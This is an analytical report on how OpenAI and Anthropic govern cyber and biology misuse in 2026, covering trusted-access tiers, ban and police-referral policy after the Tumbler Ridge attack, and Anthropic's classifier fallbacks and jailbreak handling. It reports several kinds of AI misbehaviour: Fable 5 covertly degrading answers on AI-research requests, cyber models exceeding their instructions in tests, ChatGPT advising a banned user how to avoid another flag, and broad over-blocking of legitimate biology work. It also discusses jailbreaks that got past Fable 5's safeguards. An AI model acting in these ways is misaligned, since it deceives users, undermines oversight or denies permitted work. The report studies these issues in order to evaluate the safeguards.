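In August 2026, OpenAI reorganised Trusted Access into two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitoring system's blocks. Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks, included a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often the models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack.

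| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the blocks made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. To give specialists more help, OpenAI had to train a different model. Blue may be much more useful for routine defensive work, which the test did not cover. The test also measured how often a model helped but not whether its answers worked.

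One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a program that bypasses the protection of stored passwords on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Criminals use such programs to take over accounts, and security teams may build them to test their defences. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. OpenAI can't tell from the request which use is intended, so it relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring what they do.

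The release came three days after OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking abilities. The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measure a model's ability, so the rating alone doesn't determine how strict the entry checks should be. The framework also names trusted access as a possible safeguard, as Goldman reported in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* therefore slightly overstates the case when it says the framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it.

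### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. At launch, OpenAI limited the public version to defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses, and blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give advanced access to a group of testers first and extend it to Daybreak Blue later.

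By late November, it had only partly done so. OpenAI listed the following rules, where "reduced refusals" means that a model helps with more security work.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
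| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Many Blue users therefore have to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI has also made approval more specific. An administrator must enable it for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app, where it is off by default, the user must switch it on for a request. OpenAI still judges misuse partly by account, however.

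On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, to selected Red customers. OpenAI rates the model Critical. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the safeguards include checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. API requests must come from approved networks by default, which makes a stolen API key much less useful. Customers with zero data retention need Private Safety Processing to use the model.

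The authorisation checks address a risk that identity checks leave open, that a verified professional may go beyond what a client has allowed. The model can also exceed its instructions without the user wanting it to. In OpenAI's own tests, run without the usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The tests did not measure users' honesty.

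### An account record that also grants access

In ordinary moderation, an account's history can mainly count against its owner, but for cybersecurity OpenAI can now also reduce refusals for users it has approved. It can apply Astra's stricter boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Members of Trusted Access who repeatedly seek harmful help can lose that access, which gives OpenAI another penalty to use before a ban.

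Moderators need signs that a user broke a rule to justify a ban, whereas applicants for Trusted Access have to persuade OpenAI to approve them. Reviewers consider applicants' identity, the work they intend to do and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A harmless hobbyist who has done nothing wrong could therefore be turned down.

Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can download open models and remove the safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The objection is strongest for independent researchers. They can apply for Blue, but they normally can't get OpenAI's most permissive models because the company accepts applications for Red only from organisations.

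## A banned account and a later attack in Tumbler Ridge

When OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity safeguards detect a seriously dangerous user, the company can ban the person and, in extreme cases, tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. It considered telling the police but decided not to. On 10 February 2026, that user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

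The attacker used firearms, not a chemical or biological weapon, but the case is unusually well documented and shows what can happen after a lab bans someone dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists weapons development alongside threats and violence as prohibited uses, and describes one process of detection, review and bans for all of them. Weaknesses in bans and police referrals are therefore likely to affect the weapons safeguards too.

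### From the flag to the second account

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had detected the user's account, so the first step worked as intended.

Human reviewers found that the user had broken the usage policy and then had to decide whether to refer the account to the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that it had considered a referral, but the details of the internal debate come from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises the Journal's first report, in which about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According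 to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a later Journal report, some employees saw the messages as a sign of real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

The ban was meant to end the user's access, but it only stopped them from using one account. OpenAI calls its action a ban. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), however, British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the company deactivated the account without permanently blocking the user. Victims' families, who are suing separately, claim that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it closes how to return, including how to get around a 30-day suspension.

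The attacker used a second account. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI, which had contacted the police after the attack, then shared the account with them.

Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, learned from large parts of both accounts that the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, received advice on avoiding another flag, and was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, but the company declined to answer his questions. The answer would show whether the detector failed or the failure came at a later step, which a better detector would not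 have fixed.

The ban may also have made the attacker harder to recognise. It separated the new conversations from the record that had alarmed reviewers, and it alerted the attacker to OpenAI's monitoring. Keeping the first account open under closer monitoring would have preserved that record, but OpenAI would have had to keep serving someone it considered dangerous.

A ban also doesn't stop someone from using another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other AI models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need an account that a lab could close.

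### What counts as imminent

In 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the user's activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning when it banned the shooter's account. Outsiders can't check that judgement against the ChatGPT conversations. British Columbia asked to see them, but OpenAI refused, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

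The attack came about eight months after the ban. OpenAI may therefore have applied its test correctly and still missed a future attacker, because someone can be dangerous long before an attack is imminent.

OpenAI has since loosened the test. Its April 2026 policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time as evidence of that risk. Experts in mental health and behaviour also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

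She also wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied those changes to accounts it had already banned, but her letter does not mention such a review. A review would have involved far fewer cases than the company's daily traffic, and it might have brought this account back to reviewers' attention.

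Requiring an imminent risk works even less well for biological weapons than for shootings. Someone building a biological weapon would probably need help for weeks or months, so a lab that waited until an attack was imminent might already have given most of that help.

The requirement of physical harm would exclude most theft and extortion by hackers, so a lab needs another reason to report those crimes. Anthropic told the authorities about the extortionist who used Claude Code, although the reported demands were for money.

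One way to set a threshold is to compare the expected benefit of a referral with its cost. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack, *d* the chance that a warning prevents the attack, *H* the harm of an attack, and *C* the cost of a referral to the user and to the police. When attacks are rare, a referral is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*d* × *H*).

If a weapon could do a hundred times as much harm, a lab should refer a user at a hundredth of the probability, provided the other terms stay the same. Imminence affects the result only indirectly. Signs that an attack is close raise *p*. An early warning may raise *d* by giving the police more time, but they may also have too little evidence to act.

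The formula does not justify reporting every biologist who triggers a classifier. A single flag on dual-use research barely raises *p*, and a police investigation could seriously disrupt a scientist's work. A lab can first use less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring or a check of the user's credentials.

### Earlier warnings and false alarms

The best argument for an earlier referral is that the police may know things about a user that the lab doesn't. Police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet. A report from OpenAI would have added evidence of an interest in violence to what they already knew. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but the earlier visits had not prevented the attack, and nobody has shown what the police would have done with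 a report.

OpenAI has defended its restraint in calling the police by citing privacy and the distress an unannounced visit can cause a young person and their family. Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff discussed about ten cases to decide when to call the police. Investigators wanted to refer users much more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. One case involved a teenager in Texas who role-played school shootings with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him, and the employees knew of no violence he had committed since. His case shows how hard it can be to tell fantasy from planning, but it does not prove that a referral would have been wrong.

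A referral can lead to the detention of the person reported. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) retells a news report about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the model had suggested or encouraged any of what he wrote.

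According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year. The company has since announced more than 200 for July to September 2026. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 times the upper end of the earlier range.

A hypothetical example shows how mistaken referrals might increase. Suppose a service with 500 million users bans 5,000 of them, or one in 100,000, for violent content in one year, and 20 of those banned will attempt an attack unless someone stops them. A strict test refers 25 people, including five of the attackers, while a looser test refers 800, including 15. Mistaken referrals therefore rise from 20 to 785. The 25 and 800 referrals roughly match OpenAI's old and new rates, but the other starting figures are assumptions.

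| Rule | People referred | Future attackers | Other people | Share who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 25 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Looser test | 800 | 15 | 785 | 1.9% |
| Report every ban for violence | 5,000 | 20 | 4,980 | 0.4% |

Moving from the strict test to the looser one means reporting about 77 other people for each additional attacker found. Moving from the looser test to reporting every ban adds about 840 other people for each additional attacker. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. In the example, the lab would have to report thousands only if it reported every ban. An intermediate test finds most of the attackers with far fewer reports.

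Some of the other people may be threatening or stalking someone, and police contact could help. The effect of a referral also depends heavily on whether officers talk to the person or arrest them. The example leaves out attackers whom the service never bans, and changing the referral test would not help find them.

### What the published numbers leave out

OpenAI's total of more than 200 is hard to interpret. Rijo notes that the company did not publish the number of resulting arrests, the countries involved or a figure for an earlier quarter. The rise since 2025 could reflect the looser test, more users, better detection or more threats. The older figure also comes from unnamed sources, who may have counted differently.

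It is also unclear how serious the referred cases were. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* covers testimony by Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, to a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. According to the article, OpenAI's referrals concerned credible and imminent plans for attacks. But OpenAI cited two news reports as evidence that referrals help, and one of them is about cyberstalking in Florida, so the total may include other kinds of threat.

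OpenAI probably made the other report, on the Brazilian case, before the quarter it was counting. The authorities released the man on 13 August after 54 days in custody, which puts his arrest around 20 June.

OpenAI reports far more cases of suspected child sexual abuse. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. US law requires those reports, and software can match a known image with near certainty. A referral over violence usually requires someone to predict what a user will do. Identifying suspected weapons development is closer to that kind of prediction than to image matching. OpenAI has not published how many of its 200 referrals, if any, concerned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

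### Changes during 2026

In the February letter, O'Leary promised Canadian ministers a direct contact for the country's police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

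OpenAI published its revised enforcement process the same month. Reviewers now refer potentially serious cases for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI still has not published how often it stops banned users from returning.

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it would also limit what ChatGPT tells users about violence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks. The rule for teenagers resembles OpenAI's biology policy, which also restricts some information regardless of the user's purpose. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if a user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

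OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to including country-level figures on bans or referrals, so the reports may not make its referral policy much easier to judge.

Less is publicly known about how other labs decide when to call the police. In its early account of enforcement, Anthropic gave no test beyond "sufficiently concerning" violations. It reports some weapons-related cases that pose no immediate threat of an attack. For example, it alerted governments to the platform that gave researchers hidden access to Claude.

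On 21 September, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, seeking damages and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. More than 30 survivors and victims' families are suing separately in California. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where any damages would probably be much smaller.

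## Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried to set in advance how much help different users could get, whereas a ban or a call to the police comes after a user has asked for help and perhaps received it. The company offered the same underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted some of those restrictions for Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

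Anthropic had released the first model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to a group of organisations that defend or run important software, and said a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the problem.

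### What happens to a flagged request

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. OpenAI had already rerouted suspicious cybersecurity requests this way, but Anthropic also applied the method to biology and chemistry. Its announcement explicitly includes chemistry, while its earlier descriptions of its classifiers had left unclear whether they covered it. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers.

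Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In Fable 5, the company blocked most of biology and chemistry, and it gave two reasons. It had become concerned about well-resourced attackers, whereas in 2025 it had concentrated on novices, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

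The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a fallback to Opus. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, explains that the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation then, Fable may fall back again. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Opus also has its own classifiers, which may block the request a second time.

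A fallback makes it reasonable to block more requests than a refusal would. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *G* the extra harm that Fable's answer could do compared with Opus's, and *c* the loss to a harmless user who gets the weaker answer. A fallback is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is roughly *p* > *c*/*G* when harmful requests are rare. If a mistaken fallback costs the user a tenth as much as a refusal, the lab can block requests that are about a tenth as likely to be harmful. But this works only while *G* is large, meaning that Opus could help an attacker much less than Fable could.

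### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simplified example shows what a lab gains and loses by widening the margin. Suppose a classifier's scores average 0 for harmless security questions and 3 for harmful requests, with each group's scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The lab blocks every request scoring above a threshold. The last column shows what happens if a jailbreak lowers every harmful request's score by 1.

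| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests missed with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If there are 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught, and lowering it from 1 to 0 blocks about 16,000 more.

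The margin also weakens jailbreaks. At a threshold of 2, the jailbreak in the example gets half of the harmful requests through, but at a threshold of 0 only one in 43. Anthropic similarly expects most jailbreaks to be minor ones that reach only into the margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful. Universal jailbreaks and narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, are more serious. The margin offers less protection against a technique that completely hides a request's purpose, because the score might then fall by much more than 1.

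Before the launch, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside tester also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period, and Anthropic conceded that it probably can't rule out such jailbreaks altogether.

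### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

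Anthropic argued that the bypass had only reached into the safety margin. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Although Anthropic ran the tests itself, the results are good evidence that the examples in the report gave an attacker little new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because repeating the same tasks with weaker models can't show what else it might have unlocked in Fable 5.

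Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company expected the answers that got through to lack the detail an attacker would need. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, but would also have been flagged dozens of times by then. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, which Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to block.

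According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of this assessment from Anthropic, the company being tested. The assessment also leaves the government's decision partly unexplained, since CAISI's praise covered the safeguards in place when the controls began.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier to close a gap that Anthropic considered minor. The classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

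Labs and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic also opened a new bounty for cyber jailbreaks and created a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

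### Narrowing the biology block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it could release a broad classifier sooner than a precise one. As a result, biologists had to wait longer than programmers for a usable version. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

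Precision is difficult in biology because medical research often involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can therefore present harmful work as ordinary research.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then updated the training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the new version had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another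 model, which by then was Opus 5.

A lab can reduce fallbacks in several ways, which affect safety differently. It can raise the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. It can also restrict fewer subjects or improve the classifier. In the example above, suppose retraining raised the average score of harmful requests from 3 to 4. The lab could then raise its threshold from 1 to 2 and still miss 2.3% of harmful requests, while the share of harmless requests it blocked would fall from 15.9% to 2.3%, a drop of about 86%.

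Anthropic changed the rules and retrained the classifier. The company checked that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figures for missed requests before and after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the improvement also weakened protection.

The meaning of the 85% figure also changed slightly. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the model's next version, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements could be true if most of the original fallbacks came from everyday questions, but either way the figure provides little information about working biologists.

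### How often Fable falls back

The only overall rate Anthropic has published is from launch, when fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback. The rate per request must have been lower, since a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Since launch, Anthropic has mostly reported changes in rates.

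| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More false positives in coding, with no figure |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 released | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
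| 9 November | Fable 5.2 released | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The September and November reductions probably did not apply to the same users, because the September figure covers Claude Code and the November figure also covers Claude.ai and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. If they did, cyber blocks in November would be 16% of their level in August (0.4 × 0.4). Part of the September reduction may also have reversed the July increase.

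Some of the September reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Anthropic's announcement describes the reduction both as 60% fewer interventions and as 60% fewer false positives. These are the same only if the old safeguards were wrong every time they stopped such a search, but Anthropic's rules did not allow these searches until September.

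Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports Anthropic's figure that total blocks fell by about 55% in Fable 5.2. If nearly all blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, the three percentages imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of the blocks in Fable 5.1, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Programmers and security staff would then have been blocked far more often than biologists, probably because many more people use Claude for programming.

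No outside group seems to have published a fallback rate. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index with fallback switched on. Opus therefore answered some of the questions for Fable, but the ranking doesn't show how many. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent test in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure triggered Fable 5.2's fallback. The request was for defensive work, but one case isn't enough to establish a rate.

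Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing them gives a better idea of how much the safeguards affect performance for users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran both tests, and a benchmark may contain a larger share of security tasks than ordinary work does.

### Who can get looser safeguards

Anthropic lets some users avoid these blocks by applying to one of two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program adjusts the cyber safeguards, and the Life Sciences Verification Program adjusts the biology ones. Approval for one programme doesn't loosen the safeguards covered by the other.

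Until October 2026, the cyber programme had one access tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models. It now also covers Mythos and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
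| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test systems, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access also needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation. A small firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can supply a client reference or a redacted report. An organisation's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can seldom establish this consent from a conversation, though it still has to trust the applicant's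 word. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Anthropic also tries to stop criminals from stealing approved access. Defense Access requires multi-factor sign-in, and customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, members also need phishing-resistant sign-in and can no longer use long-lived keys. These rules would have made it much harder for the activist to work through stolen keys for a month.

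No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic normally keeps the conversations of approved users, and by default the programme requires human review of automated flags. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time. The classifiers remain active in every tier, so they may still block some legitimate work.

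A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. Its own staff may use Claude on a client's behalf, but Anthropic does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a person who can steer a model directly is a greater risk than one who receives only a finished result, such as a fix for a vulnerability. On the same reasoning, Anthropic lets business customers outside the programme use Claude Security, in which Mythos scans their code and suggests fixes. These customers see its findings but can't ask it to write an exploit.

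The life sciences programme started more slowly. In June, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of researchers within weeks. By 1 September it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. IntuitionLabs, a company that writes about life sciences software, described the programme as invite-only. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. In its announcements, Anthropic explains much less about what biologists have to prove than it does for security teams on its help page.

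Anthropic's help-centre index, *Safeguards*, lists identity verification and the cyber programme alongside warnings, appeals, age checks and the detection of child abuse material. Anthropic therefore presents them to users as parts of one system, though the index does not show whether the same staff run them.

These checks would only partly solve the problem that forced the suspension in June. Ordinary Fable users don't have to join a verification programme, and the driving licences that Anthropic accepts as identification usually don't show nationality. If the government issued a similar order, Anthropic might have to cut off the general public again.

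### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses and traffic through other companies' clouds. It wanted to use the data to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to identify false positives. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it.

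Some businesses can't let another company store their conversations, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The customer stores prompts and replies in cloud infrastructure it controls, and automated monitoring runs on them there. By default, the customer also does any human review. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing similarly keeps the content under the customer's control.

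This should work well against a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login, because the customer wants to catch them too. It gives less protection if the customer is the attacker, or if its reviewers don't recognise dangerous biology or hacking. Anthropic calls the system state of the art at preventing misuse, but its announcement of Fable 5.1 includes no test results to support that.

The system was not yet available in mid-November 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends a similar exception to eligible members of the cyber programme who already had a no-retention arrangement. Some approved security teams can therefore use Anthropic's least restricted model without the company keeping the record of conversations it had asked for in June. The real-time classifiers still run.

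### What researchers objected to

The angriest complaints at launch were about a restriction on AI research, not on weapons. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable quietly weakened its answers when it detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

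Social networks have long used a similar method, often called shadow banning, showing a user's posts to fewer people without telling the user. Secrecy makes the filter harder to evade, but users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer might also have drawn false conclusions from it. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the restriction visible, so these requests now fall back openly like the others.

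Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected more broadly that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while restricting everyone else. Much the same was true in biology, where the company's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, by its own estimate. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported further results from Mythos and Opus, and acknowledged that the company's most capable model still blocked life science research for others. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* noted that Fable was promoted as a tool for drug discovery but rerouted questions about biology and chemistry.

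Anthropic's best defence is that the alternative was to release Fable later for everyone. A biologist who got an answer from Opus was no worse off than if Fable had not existed, and other users got the new model sooner. This defence is convincing for a block that lasts a few weeks, but less so after several months, when the biologist's competitors may have access while the biologist still waits for approval. It never applied to the hidden restriction, because an openly labelled answer from Opus might have been better than a secretly weakened one from Fable.

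Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks. If a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development stops a request before Fable has written anything, the customer still pays for the request and for any answer from Opus. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the fewest false positives. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same stage, which implies that its cyber classifiers still produce more false positives. Charging by volume is a sensible way to discourage spammers, who depend on cheap messages. It may also deter people who send thousands of test prompts, but it would do little to deter someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

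### Fable 5.2 and an ageing fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 still blocks authorised attack testing, exploit development and most biological research. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. The company had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 after testing by its own staff and outside organisations.

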